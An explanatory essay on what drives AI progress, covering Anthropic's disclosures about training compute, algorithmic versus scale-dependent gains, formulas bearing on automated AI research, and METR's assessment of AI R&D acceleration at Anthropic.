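All the estimates based on published models depend on how much compute each model used, which leading companies seldom reveal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss since its early models. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many used far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (机器之心, 2026).

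If outsiders overestimated the training compute of recent models, they underestimated how efficient those models were. Suppose they estimated that a new model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs when it used 10²⁶. Its recipe is then three times as efficient as they thought. If they had estimated a 6× gain over the previous year, the correct figure is 18×, provided their compute estimate for the older model was right. If they overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, the gain is still 6×.

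Kaplan's claim is also evidence that larger training runs aren't the main cause of recent progress. Anson Ho had similarly observed that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and he thought better data was a more likely reason than scale-dependent algorithms. Kaplan's claim doesn't show how much of the progress came from data, because "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data. The published curves show loss against time, so they don't separate the causes either. They also don't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Compute also matters outside the final run, and Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

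### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

The shares matter for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. If better algorithms alone can keep raising capabilities, progress could accelerate even with no new chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have argued that earlier forecasts set the rate of software progress too low, at 3× a year, and Anson Ho agrees that a higher rate makes such an acceleration more likely. But Ho also thinks these forecasts ignored scale-dependence, which makes an acceleration less likely, and on balance came to consider it less likely than before.

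An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show why it matters whether gains from better algorithms depend on scale. In the usual formula, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In the other, an extreme case of scale-dependence, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. If *T* stays at 10 while *A* rises from 5 to 10 to 20, the first formula gives 50, 100 and 200, and the second gives 50, 100 and 100.

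The appendix says that Gundlach and colleagues "conclusively" proved the first formula wrong, which is too strong a claim for experiments on models of under 30 million parameters, though the experiments do give good reason to doubt the formula. Past gains also can't show what automated researchers would find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) similarly distinguishes the concrete questions that researchers can study from the question about the future that they care about. If past algorithms mostly helped large models, that may be because developers wanted to improve large models.

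### Why Anthropic sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company and wanted to know how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research work. More compute for experiments and continuing returns from training models to reason could also have sped up development. All three grew together, so the faster pace alone can't show how much each contributed.

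Outsiders can't do much to resolve this because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

The cause of an earlier acceleration is hard to identify even with public data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues found nearly the same date with the method behind the index, but they place it several months before reasoning models took off. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the date, and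 perhaps the acceleration itself, could be partly due to noise. Anthropic could measure the effect of AI assistance on its own work by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without its newest models, and giving both the same compute.
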